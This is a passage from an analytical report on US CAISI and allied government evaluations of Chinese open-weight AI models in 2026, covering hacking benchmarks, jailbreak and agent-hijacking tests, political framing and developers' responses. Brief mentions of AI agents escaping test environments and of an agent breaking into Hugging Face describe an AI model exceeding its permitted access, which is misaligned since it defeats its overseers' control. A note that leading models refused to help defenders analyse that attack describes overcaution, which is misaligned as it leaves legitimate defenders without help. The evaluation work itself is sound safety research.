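CAISI did not name the official who approved either July report, and its leadership changed between the two. Chris Fall was director when the GLM-5.2 report came out on Friday, 17 July. The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation the following Monday, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026). Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on 30 June, took over as acting head of CAISI, and the Kimi K3 assessment came out three days later. Each man may have approved the report published during his tenure, but the decision could also have come from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick or the White House.

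Fall had been in the post for only three months. The White House had removed his predecessor, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in April. Transformer links the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In his August letter, Ro Khanna said both men had reportedly been dismissed, but a Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment had always been temporary. In July the department expected to announce a new director within weeks. In November, ABC News reported that CAISI still had no permanent leader and that its staff answered to the White House.

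The turnover didn't obviously slow the work, since the Kimi K3 report, CAISI's fastest, came out in the same week as Fall's resignation. It more likely affects who wins disputes about publication. An acting director who also runs the rest of NIST has limited time for a dispute with the National Cyber Director, and less standing than someone appointed to lead CAISI. If staff answer directly to the White House, the people with the strongest political interest in a flattering comparison with China can also decide whether to publish it, which would weaken readers' trust even if nobody altered the results.

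CAISI had little power to begin with. It tested one of Anthropic's models days before the government restricted access to the model, and Transformer judged that the results had hardly influenced the decision. In May the Commerce Department deleted, without explanation, a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. A bill called the AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's role into law and raise its annual funding from about $15 million to $20 million. Writing the role into law would make CAISI harder to abolish or ignore, but it would protect publication only if Congress also required the results to be public, or at least required officials to give a reason for withholding them.

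### The September advisory

The security agencies also published about Chinese AI companies. On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) issued a joint advisory accusing China-based companies of "industrial-scale distillation campaigns", in the words of its title on the NSA website. Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

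The advisory concerns how the companies obtained some of their models' abilities, while CAISI's reports cover what the models can do. An exploit written by GLM-5.3 is equally dangerous whether Z.ai developed the skill itself or copied it. The source of the abilities matters more for predicting the lag. If Chinese laboratories depend heavily on answers from American models, better protection of those models could widen the gap, and a trend line through past scores wouldn't show that in advance.

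The two kinds of publication also need different evidence. An outside laboratory can download GLM-5.2 and check most of CAISI's cyber scores, but it can't check who was behind millions of queries to an American company's service. The company holds the records, and the intelligence behind the accusation is probably secret, so readers have to trust the agencies much more. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the CCP drew on the advisory in their investigation and went further, concluding that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models.

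Evaluations could usefully be distributed the way the advisory was. WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) passed the advisory on to water utilities two days after it was published, with a marking that lets recipients share it freely. Such sector networks reach operators who don't read NIST's website. The September case also shows that the NSA, which helps run the classified tests, can issue a public warning when its leaders want one.

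### Results within 72 hours

According to Huxiu, Remler proposed in a 2026 report for the Center for a New American Security that the Commerce Department publish a national-security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese model release. The assessment would cover weaknesses such as jailbreaks and agent hijacking. CISA would issue alerts, and a new network modelled on groups like WaterISAC would share information about AI threats.

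Delay makes an evaluation less useful when models replace one another so quickly. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for 30 days before Kimi K3 appeared, and CAISI took 31 days to publish. If CAISI had published the report on the day it was finished, defenders could have used it for eight days while it still described the leading open-weight model.

Remler argues in Just Security that the Kimi K3 assessment shows what governments can do in days when they have clear direction. It does, but it was a much smaller job than the GLM-5.2 assessment. The two institutes ran two hacking tests on Kimi K3 in a week. The GLM-5.2 assessment also covered hijacking, biology and general ability, and CAISI completed it 22 days after the model's release.

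A rough calculation shows how little a single benchmark can say about a lag in months. Kimi K3 earned 32 percent of the marks on ExploitBench's 41 tasks. If each task were all or nothing, the standard error would be

√(0.32 × 0.68 / 41) = 0.073, or 7.3 percentage points.

The 95 percent range then runs from about 18 to 46 percent. On CAISI's scale, where 400 points mean ten times the odds, the two ends are about 240 points apart if the tasks are equally hard. The American frontier's overall score rose by roughly 54 points a month between August 2025 and April 2026, so the range equals more than four months of progress. The equivalent range for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI tested on nine benchmarks, was about one month.

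Partial marks make the true sampling error smaller than this, while differences in difficulty make the spread in points larger. Neither correction addresses the bigger problem that all 41 flaws are in one program. UK AISI and CAISI were right not to give a lag in months for Kimi K3.

Evaluators need far less data to detect large differences. Kimi K3 trailed the strongest models in code execution by enough to show that it was well below the frontier. Refusal tests can be quick for the same reason, since a company choosing a model doesn't need an exact figure to rule out one that answers nearly every malicious request. The think tank's choice of jailbreaks and hijacking for the first three days is therefore sensible, provided that evaluators use known attacks, which takes less time than finding new ones, and say so.

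Reporting hacking ability quickly is riskier because a mistake in the test set-up can hide most of that ability, as happened in the Japanese institute's first test of GLM-5.3. A government that published such a score on day three would later have to persuade people that a model it had called weak was dangerous. Early findings also spread quickly. Three weeks after the preliminary result on Kimi K3's safeguards appeared, Khanna quoted it to a cabinet secretary.

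The proposal would also have to specify when the 72 hours begin. If they began when Moonshot first offered Kimi K3 through a hosted service, the deadline would have been 19 July, eight days before the weights were due. Moonshot would have had time to improve the safeguards, but the evaluators would have had to rely on someone else's hosting. If the 72 hours began when the weights were released, the evaluators could test a private copy, but attackers would have the same weights three days before the warning.

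A fixed deadline would give officials less time to see whether a result suited them, and readers would notice if a report was missing. The GLM-5.2 report came out nine days after it was completed, three times the proposed limit, so the department would have to agree the format and the approval in advance. A short notice after three days, limited to refusals, known hijacking attacks and any very large gap in hacking ability, would be accurate enough to be useful if a full assessment followed within about a month. UK AISI planned a follow-up of this kind for Kimi K3. CAISI would probably need more money to do this for every major release. Remler estimates that $60 million a year, about four times CAISI's present budget, would pay for regular evaluations of Chinese models along with the rest of its work.

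## How officials presented the findings and what critics said

Even an accurate report can mislead people if the official announcing it claims more than the testers found, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did with the first DeepSeek report in September 2025. In NIST's announcement, he called it a "groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI" and said it made clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". He also said it showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

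CAISI was more modest in the report than in the announcement, which gave Lutnick a whole paragraph but left out two of the report's warnings. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*, CAISI warned that its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations" and that including models did not "assert their superiority over any other model". The second warning is probably a standard disclaimer, and it is hard to reconcile with CAISI's finding that the best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark.

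### What the scores support

Lutnick's claim of dominance has the strongest support in hacking. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, from scores CAISI published in December 2025 with its Kimi K2 Thinking report.

| Test | Subject | DeepSeek V3.1 | gpt-oss | Best American model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Hacking | 36.7 | 42.2 | 66.7 |
| Cybench | Hacking | 40.0 | 49.5 | 73.5 |
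| SWE-Bench Verified | Software repairs | 54.8 | 42.6 | 66.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 89.0 | 85.5 | 90.2 |
| MMMLU | General knowledge, several languages | 82.2 | 77.7 | 87.7 |
| GPQA | Science | 79.3 | 71.2 | 86.9 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 86.2 | 82.3 | 91.8 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 77.6 | 72.9 | 91.9 |

The best American model solved over 80 percent more of the hacking tasks than V3.1, about 22 percent more of the software repairs, and only about 1 percent more of the MMLU-Pro questions. GPT-5 beat V3.1 on all eight tests, so the American lead didn't depend on choosing a different American model for each test.

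But the claim is wrong for a company that wants to run a model on its own machines. Of the four American models in the evaluation, such a company could use only gpt-oss, because the others are closed-weight. V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of the eight tests, including by 12 points on software repairs, and gpt-oss led only in hacking.

Lutnick's warning about foreign AI goes furthest beyond the data. The hijacking rates were a good reason not to let a DeepSeek agent read untrusted email, but CAISI had tested three DeepSeek models and none from France, South Korea or even another Chinese developer. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) quotes a post on X in which Lutnick said that DeepSeek lagged "especially in cyber and software engineering". That claim matches the scores much better, but he repeated the warning about foreign AI in the same post.

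### How others retold the findings

Journalists also introduced errors. Tom's Hardware wrote that the American models had won every test, but NIST had said they won almost every benchmark. MeriTalk reported that DeepSeek's best model cost 35 percent more than one American model for similar work, when NIST had said the American model cost 35 percent less. If a job costs $65 with the American model and $100 with DeepSeek, DeepSeek costs about 54 percent more, so MeriTalk's error made DeepSeek look less expensive than NIST had found.

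Supporters of restrictions used the report to argue for measures that its findings didn't really support. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman from Illinois, hoped it would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. But CAISI ran the weights on its own servers, so it had no findings about what DeepSeek's app might send to China from an official's phone.

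Divyansh Kaushik of Beacon Global Strategies, a consultancy, told Axios that the evaluation confirmed old warnings about PRC models, adding, "It's like Huawei on steroids." The US government restricted Huawei, a Chinese maker of telephone network equipment, largely because it feared that the Chinese government could use the equipment to spy. NIST's announcement does not report any such hidden access in DeepSeek's models. Kaushik's narrower claims, that the models are easier to subvert and repeat party narratives more often, match the DeepSeek results, although he applied them to Chinese models in general.

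### Softer language in later reports

The title of the 2025 announcement says that CAISI "Finds Shortcomings and Risks", and the text twice calls DeepSeek's models "far more susceptible" to attack. Three months later, CAISI published its Kimi K2 Thinking report with a neutral title and no quotation from a minister. It described the model as a sign of "growing depth in the PRC's AI sector" and as an advance for open-weight models, but reported that few people were using it. A month after release, Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same age, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss.

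In May 2026 CAISI listed V4 Pro's cost advantage among its key findings, although NIST had used cost as an argument against DeepSeek the previous autumn. The announcements for V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 do not mention any politicians.

The GLM-5.2 report reads most like a scientific document. CAISI puts error bars on its charts, calls the results on safeguards and security "mixed", and lists Z.ai's own claims beside its findings, commenting where the two disagree. It also gives the model somewhat grudging credit for resisting hijacking. CAISI describes GLM-5.2 in the body of the report as "probably" more robust against hijacking than other open-weight models, but writes in the summary that it "appears potentially" more robust, and only than the other Chinese ones. The summary covers jailbreaks in the same sentence, which may explain the weaker wording, but people who read only the summary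 get a less favourable account.

CAISI also hedges its praise more than its criticism. It says without qualification that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow help with writing exploits. Some of this difference is reasonable, because CAISI watched the model work on ten exploit tasks without refusing, whereas assessing robustness partly means guessing about attacks that nobody has tried yet.

The change in tone may have had little to do with a new policy on fairness. GLM-5.2 was a better model than the DeepSeek models of 2025, so there was more to praise, and the later announcements may have drawn less political attention. Lutnick could also still comment elsewhere, as he had on X.

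NIST updated the DeepSeek announcement on 20 November 2025 without saying what it had changed. The figures and Lutnick's statement are the same as in the version that the trade magazine *Quality Digest* reprinted on 29 October, and the headline and opening sentence match those in NIST's bulletin to email subscribers. So the update didn't correct any of the main findings or soften Lutnick's claims.

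The reprint differs from NIST's current page by a few words. CAISI's task is to assess risks from "foreign AI systems" in the reprint, but from "adversaries' AI systems" on the page. NIST may have hardened the wording in its November update, but it's at least as likely that the magazine's editor softened it, since the reprint has other small changes of style. The update may instead have concerned a link or the attached report.

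CAISI often updates these pages without explanation. It updated the Kimi K2 Thinking page after four weeks, the V4 Pro page after a day, and the Kimi K3 page after three weeks. A one-line note on each change would take almost no effort and let readers know whether a score had changed.

### The case against the DeepSeek report

The most detailed criticism of the 2025 report came from Eric Hartford, who builds open models, including some with their refusals removed. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he calls the report a "political hit piece disguised as science". He argues that NIST wanted to protect American companies from a free competitor and that it presented the ordinary weaknesses of open models as a Chinese threat.

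In his essay, he stresses that the report contains no evidence of spyware or back doors, which NIST didn't allege. He invites readers to run DeepSeek's weights with a network monitor and see that nothing leaves the machine. That is a sensible reply to the rumours about spying that he says followed the report, but it doesn't address the hijacking results, because an attacker can also hijack an agent that runs on a company's own server.

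Hartford is more convincing when he separates three ways of using DeepSeek. Using the company's own app sends data to China, running the downloaded weights doesn't, and using the model through another host may or may not, depending on the host. NIST's short announcement doesn't explain these differences, and politicians blurred them further. In his letter about CAISI, Senator Budd (2026) wrote that the DeepSeek research helps businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms", although CAISI had tested models, not platforms.

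Hartford also asks why CAISI didn't compare DeepSeek with open models such as Meta's Llama and France's Mistral. He says it used no other open models, but it did include OpenAI's gpt-oss. One model is still a small sample, so the report couldn't show whether DeepSeek was unusually weak or typical of open-weight models.

It isn't clear how much gpt-oss helps CAISI's case on jailbreaks. Hartford calls the larger version "hilariously easy to jailbreak" but gives no test results. NIST gives one figure for the American models, 8 percent, and doesn't list gpt-oss separately. If that is a plain average of all four models, gpt-oss answered at most 32 percent of requests, assuming the other three answered none, which is about a third of R1-0528's 94 percent. If CAISI left gpt-oss out of this test, Hartford's objection still applies.

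Later results from GLM-5.2 are better evidence against claims by both Lutnick and Hartford. The model is Chinese and open-weight, yet it refused most openly malicious requests, and none of the public attacks hijacked it. DeepSeek's poor results therefore can't be explained simply by nationality or open weights. Hartford's other suggestion, that DeepSeek had spent less on safety training, fits both models' results better.

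His complaint about secret tests is partly right, because independent laboratories can't rerun CAISI's private questions on party narratives. But according to Tom's Hardware, the same CAISI report also used many public tests, including seven for software, knowledge and mathematics, and AgentDojo, a framework for testing hijacking. Anyone who suspected CAISI of inventing DeepSeek's low scores could have checked a good part of them.

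Hartford also objects that CAISI tested for Chinese bias but not American bias, and the published results support him. CAISI put its questions about Chinese Communist Party narratives to the American models too, but those questions can't show whether an answer repeats the American government's line. The Action Plan's instructions covered only the party. A fairer test would also score every model against the American government's talking points on the same disputes.

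Tom's Hardware's complaint that the report left out V3.2 is weaker, because DeepSeek released that model the same week as the report, so CAISI could hardly have included it.

Critics of the later reports have mostly argued about method. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, object that CAISI tested V4 Pro with a very simple agent, although developers train their models to work with fuller coding tools such as Claude Code. They want evaluators to give each model the tools and prompts that suit it. CAISI used the same simple agent for the American models, so its choice isn't obviously partisan. Brand and Lambert also disagree with each other about the result. Brand thinks the best open models are close to the closed ones, while Lambert thinks the closed models are further ahead.

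The criticism that a promoter of American industry was judging its competitors applies more to how the 2025 report was presented than to its numbers. If CAISI had been rigging its tests, it probably would not have published a table in which V3.1 beats OpenAI's open-weight model, or told American businesses that V4 Pro was the cheaper choice. But CAISI's political superiors did use its results to promote American products, which gave critics a fair reason to distrust the rest of its work.

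### Opposite readings of the Kimi K3 result

News outlets drew very different headlines from the joint assessment of Kimi K3. In *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, Shen (2026) wrote for the South China Morning Post that the result challenged Washington's "brewing anxiety" about Chinese open models. TechInformed based its headline, *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, on the model's one success in ten attempts. Both headlines are accurate, but each omits the finding the other reports.

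Politicians also quote the findings selectively. In his August letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026) quoted the finding that Kimi K3's safeguards hadn't stopped it from attempting attacks, but not the finding that it performed far below the leading models. He also cited reports that the model had escaped from a test environment that month and reached the open internet. He wanted CAISI to publish more about Chinese propaganda, which was the opposite of Hartford's complaint.

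Shen reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, compared with 32.2 percent for Kimi K3. The evaluators had switched off the American models' filters, so a politician who cites the gap as proof of American superiority is also saying that American companies have built the best tools for writing attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* mentions that the filters were off and that the simulated network had no defenders.

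The Decoder also suggests that Kimi K3 was weak at hacking because Moonshot had trained it on answers from Anthropic's models, whose filters block advanced hacking requests. The government report doesn't make this argument. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored far higher on the same test soon afterwards. If such filters do keep hacking skill out of copied answers, Z.ai's model must have gained that skill another way.

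### Ways to make the results more credible

Two governments put their names to the Kimi K3 assessment. In Just Security, Daniel Remler argues that regular joint assessments would make restrictions harder for Beijing to dismiss as protectionism. The United States and nine other governments already share testing methods through an international network, and Remler would also include countries outside it, such as India, Israel and Taiwan. NIST lists two earlier joint tests with Britain, from when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. Both took place before the models were released.

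Having a British partner makes the findings somewhat more credible. Remler observes that UK AISI had never given a Chinese model a standalone assessment before Kimi K3, so a sceptic in Beijing could conclude that Britain joined in when Washington needed support. AISI's July analysis, which it did alone, weakens that reading a little because it also covered Chinese models. Still, in the one-line summary on its website, UK AISI says only that Kimi K3 trails the leading American models, and doesn't mention the completed attack. An Indian partner would probably persuade more doubters, because India is less closely tied to Washington.

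UK AISI and CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on different hacking tasks, and both found that it performed about as well as Opus 4.6. Because the tests were separate, each result supports the other. A joint report would be weaker evidence because it wouldn't show that either institute had repeated the other's work.

CAISI says it chose its benchmarks for V4 Pro in advance, a claim that would be more convincing if readers could check it. CAISI could publish a dated list of its tests before a model comes out. For private tests, it could also publish a hash of the question file, a short string of characters that a standard program computes from the file's contents. Changing even one question would produce a different hash, so an auditor who later saw the questions could confirm that CAISI hadn't swapped any after a disappointing result. The hash wouldn't show whether the questions were fair.

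Public tests let outsiders repeat the work, but developers may train their models for them. One compromise is to publish the scores and calculations even when the questions are secret. *How far behind are open models?* does this with 17 benchmarks, eight of them private, and posts its data and code so that anyone can check the analysis. It puts open models eight to ten months behind on the private tests and four to six on the public ones, which supports CAISI's view that public tests make open models look better than they are.

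A full report on an American model in the format of the GLM-5.2 report would answer Hartford most directly, but nobody has tried this yet. Remler rightly proposes one standard for American and foreign models, but he adds that "no Chinese model would come close" to passing. Predicting the result before the standard exists makes it seem less neutral.

For closed models, CAISI would need the developer's cooperation or some leverage. It already has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, to support AI evaluations during procurement. Officials could make a public report a condition of sale. CAISI needs no one's permission to test an American open-weight model such as Amazon's Ergo, and could repeat the tests it ran on GLM-5.2.

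## What Chinese developers and other governments did afterwards

Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026, four weeks after CAISI published mixed findings on the safeguards of GLM-5.2. In October, three months after UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks, Moonshot released a successor that it had trained on less hacking material. Neither company appears to have credited the evaluators for its decision, and both had other reasons to be careful.

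### Chinese official reactions

No Chinese official appears to have replied publicly to any of CAISI's six reports. When the Chinese government defended its AI companies in 2026, it was responding to other American actions.

China's Commerce Ministry flatly rejected the accusation that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distillation from American models, while also arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out both positions in its translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, and calls the statement the government's first direct response to the accusation. The statement came after Kimi K3's release, but it addressed how Moonshot had made the model, not how well the model could hack.

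China's Foreign Ministry and Commerce Ministry both commented on 9 September, the day after the American security agencies issued their advisory on distillation. Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, said she had not read the specific reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). She attributed China's progress to self-reliance and asked Washington to stop smearing China, according to Xinhua's *Spokesperson dismisses accusations that Chinese AI firms "copy" U.S. technologies* (2026). The Commerce Ministry's spokesperson was sharper, saying that American companies have distilled Chinese models too and threatening "resolute countermeasures" if Washington uses distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese firms, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

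On 20 October, Mao took a question about reports that the US government had told its agencies to stop using DeepSeek and other Chinese AI tools. She replied that China opposes stretching the concept of national security and politicising trade and technology, according to Xinhua's *外交部：中方一贯反对将科技经贸问题政治化* (2026).

The lack of a reply to the tests may not mean much, because spokespeople at press briefings mostly answer reporters' questions, and nobody may have asked about ExploitBench. An accusation of copying can also lead to sanctions, so the ministries had good reason to contest it quickly. It is harder to know what Beijing would say about CAISI's finding that a Chinese company had released the best open-weight model for hacking, because the finding is both embarrassing and flattering.

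State media covered the same models without discussing the evaluations. A Global Times editorial, which People's Daily Online republished as *Why have China's large AI models taken the world by storm* (2026), praised Kimi K3 as a triumph of open-source principles. It appeared on 20 July, three days before the British and American assessment, so it can't have been a reply to it.

The closest thing to a rebuttal was *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026), a Global Times article published on the same day as that assessment. An AI agent built on OpenAI's technology had broken into Hugging Face. Leading American models declined to help analyse the attack because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2. The article presents this as an answer to the prejudice of "some US political elites" against Chinese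 models.

CAISI had reported six days earlier that GLM-5.2 would help write exploits. The Hugging Face case doesn't contradict that finding, since analysing an attack is a different task from building one. But it does show that strict filters can hinder a defender in an emergency, and a test that counts only refusals of harmful requests doesn't measure this.

### Why Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3

Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners two weeks before it released the weights. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* quotes the company's explanation that the model's skills help defenders but "also create clear dual-use risks". Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, told Reuters that as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety publicly as the reason for delaying open weights (reported in eWeek's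 *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*).

Neither that explanation nor Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 refers to a government report, but the model card contains some signs that Z.ai had read the governments' work. In July, CAISI had pointed out that Z.ai published no results on hacking, agent security or safeguards. A month later, the company listed results on three hacking benchmarks. One was ExploitBench, which CAISI had used, and Z.ai now included a score for the older GLM-5.2 too.

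Z.ai may have copied Kimi K3's ExploitBench score from the governments' joint assessment. It gives the model 32.2 percent, the same figure the South China Morning Post reported from the assessment, and two separate runs of a test like this would rarely agree to a tenth of a point. Z.ai's notes on ExploitBench also describe running only GLM-5.3. For GLM-5.2, Z.ai gives 24.4 percent and the assessment gave 24 percent. Z.ai cites no source for the Kimi K3 score, which could also have come from elsewhere, such as a public leaderboard.

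If Z.ai was responding to CAISI, it responded only in part. The model card has no hijacking results or refusal rates, although CAISI had found both missing. Z.ai said it had added safeguards to reject malicious requests while allowing defensive testing, according to eWeek. But Anthropic's researchers judged the released model's safeguards to be weak.

Z.ai's own tests probably did more than CAISI's to persuade it to wait. GLM-5.3 solved 105 of the 869 exploit-writing tasks in ExploitGym within two hours of working time, compared with 29 for GLM-5.2. The company writes on the model card that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". This seems a little inconsistent with Axios's report that Z.ai had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise. But Z.ai may have been surprised by the gains in exploiting flaws, which were larger than the gains in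 finding them. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, the score rose only from 77.2 to 84.5 percent.

Z.ai could also follow the example of Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both given their strongest models to a limited group of partners first. Several laboratories had just disclosed that AI agents had broken out of test environments and into outside systems. Chinese rules may have played a part too. Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, described policy analysts who thought regulation might soon tighten. Her article appeared on 8 July, nine days before CAISI published anything about GLM-5.2.

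The two-week delay gave defenders modest help. Z.ai launched a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities, more than 1,000 of them rated critical or high, that its models had found in 269 open-source projects. It also offered to scan projects for their maintainers. Two weeks is a short time to repair that many flaws, since security researchers commonly give a developer about 90 days before publishing the details of a single flaw.

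*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restriction with the policy at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to stay registered for as long as they use the models most capable of hacking. Z.ai could not have copied that policy and still released the weights, and it acknowledged that it would lose control of how people modified the model. Hugging Face has since counted about 410,000 downloads in one month of the full GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion parameters. A smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, has 320 billion.

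### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from parts of its next model's training, which is a more lasting measure than a delay. These parts included the simulated environments in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for succeeding, but the company kept general programming tasks. According to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026), the company said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

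Moonshot says it reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills. The model scored 81.0 percent on the company's in-house test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, while a comparable version without the restrictions scored 90.5 percent. The restrictions therefore doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But the earlier Kimi K3 had scored only 33 percent, as The Next Web reported in October in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The unrestricted version had gained 57.5 points over Kimi K3, and the restrictions removed 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth.

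The size of the remaining gain suggests that a model can become much better at hacking without much practice at it. Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro on its Kimi website as Kimi K3 with far more trial-and-error training across hundreds of subjects. Someone who can understand a large program, test ideas and keep going for hours already has much of what an attacker needs, and the same is probably true of a model. GLM-5.3's improvement also came entirely from further training of an existing base model. If general programming skill carries over to hacking this well, a developer can't remove most of the danger without also making the model worse at its main job.

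Removing training data has one advantage over teaching a model to refuse. Refusals can be trained away with little computing, but restoring a missing skill takes suitable exercises and more computing. Removing data is therefore the better intervention for an open-weight model. A criminal group with its own collection of exploits might still recover the lost 9.5 points, and the 81 percent is available to everyone.

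Moonshot's stated aim is also loose enough that, read literally, it would have allowed the company to release the unrestricted version as long as some American model was better at hacking. A company whose models trail the best closed ones by a few months will almost never extend the absolute frontier, whatever it leaves in the training data. Perhaps Moonshot meant the frontier of open-weight models, or chose to be more careful than its aim required.

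The timing suggests that the joint assessment could have influenced the decision. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained Kimi K3, so Moonshot probably settled much of the new training after it released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and the assessment came out a week after that release. The remedy fits the published findings less well, because the obvious response to weak safeguards would have been to make the model refuse more requests.

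China Daily names no government report among Moonshot's reasons, and other pressures were at least as strong. The company had just raised money at a valuation of about $50 billion and was aiming to list its shares in Hong Kong in early 2027, according to a Bloomberg report that China Daily cites. A major cyberattack traced to its model would have badly hurt that plan. Washington was threatening sanctions over distillation, and Z.ai had shown in August that a Chinese company could restrict hacking skills without losing its reputation for openness. The assessment may have been one influence among several, but showing that it caused the change would require testimony from someone at Moonshot.

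The 81 percent comes from Moonshot's own test, which isn't comparable with ExploitBench. Because the weights are public, outsiders such as CAISI could now run ExploitBench on K3.1 Pro and compare its score with Kimi K3's 32 percent. If K3.1 Pro did much better, defenders would need to know that, even though its developer had tried to hold it back.

### Chinese tests of American models

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published the nearest Chinese equivalent to CAISI's work before CAISI released any of its reports. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), its researchers tested American and Chinese models in seven risk areas, including cyberattack, biology and deception. They placed each model in a green, yellow or red zone using thresholds set for each risk, and reported that none reached the red zone.

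The laboratory asked whether a model had become dangerous, while CAISI's headline findings concern how far Chinese models are behind American ones. A reader in either country can use a danger threshold without caring who is ahead. But zones are a coarse measure. Two models in the yellow zone may differ as much as GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview do, and a defender deciding what to patch first would learn more from CAISI's scores.

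A Chinese institute also can't test most leading American models the way CAISI tested GLM-5.2. It can download gpt-oss, but it can only use closed models through a company's service, presumably with the filters on and the developer able to see the questions. It couldn't match CAISI's unfiltered tests without help from Anthropic or OpenAI.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, runs its own programme, and ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes its latest round. The same newsletter discusses an interview that helps explain why public Chinese results are less common. Chinese rules for frontier AI rely mainly on researchers' ethics and "timely reporting to the government", and don't require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. A regulator that learns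 about dangers through private reports has less need to publish test scores.

Non-governmental groups in China publish more regularly. Concordia AI launched the second version of its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in Shanghai on 19 July 2026. In August its newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold as multiple models crossed a key threshold.

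China's security services have been blunter and less informative. In September, Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, cited Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China. Chen's article, in the journal of China's internet regulator, listed six major risks from AI and put the threat to political security first.

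That was a warning by an intelligence chief, not an evaluation. It is closer to the American advisory on distillation, published a week before Martin's story, than to any of CAISI's reports. Chen Yixin could still have found useful evidence in CAISI's work, because the GLM-5.2 report includes Mythos Preview's hacking scores.

### Tests, bans and warnings elsewhere

Other governments have published work on Chinese models, but only some of it involves testing. Japan's AI Safety Institute did the work most similar to CAISI's, running ExploitBench on GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency and Estonia's foreign intelligence service examined political content.

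Taiwan and South Korea looked mainly at the products. In November 2025, Taiwan's National Security Bureau published an inspection of five Chinese chatbots, including DeepSeek's. Its partners checked the apps against 15 security indicators, such as whether an app collected data it didn't need, and found violations in all five apps. They also questioned the chatbots about politics. South Korea's privacy regulator found in April 2025 that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including what they typed, to another Chinese company without the users' consent.

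Those findings are a better argument for keeping DeepSeek's app off an official's phone than anything in CAISI's reports, which cover only the weights.

| Body | What it examined | What it published |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 | Test scores |
| Swedish Psychological Defence Agency | Political content in models linked to China | Test results |
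| Estonia's foreign intelligence service | DeepSeek's answers on Estonia and Ukraine | Examples |
| Taiwan's National Security Bureau | Five Chinese chatbots | App inspection and examples |
| South Korea's privacy regulator | DeepSeek's service | Findings on data transfers |
| Italy's data protection authority | DeepSeek's handling of personal data | An order to stop |
| China's Ministry of State Security | Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber | A warning |

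Italy's regulator issued its order in January 2025 after DeepSeek gave unsatisfactory answers about personal data. The regulator did not need to test the model's behavior, so a buyer can learn nothing from the order about hijacking or jailbreaks. News stories that list such bans beside CAISI's results can make it seem that many governments have independently found the same faults.

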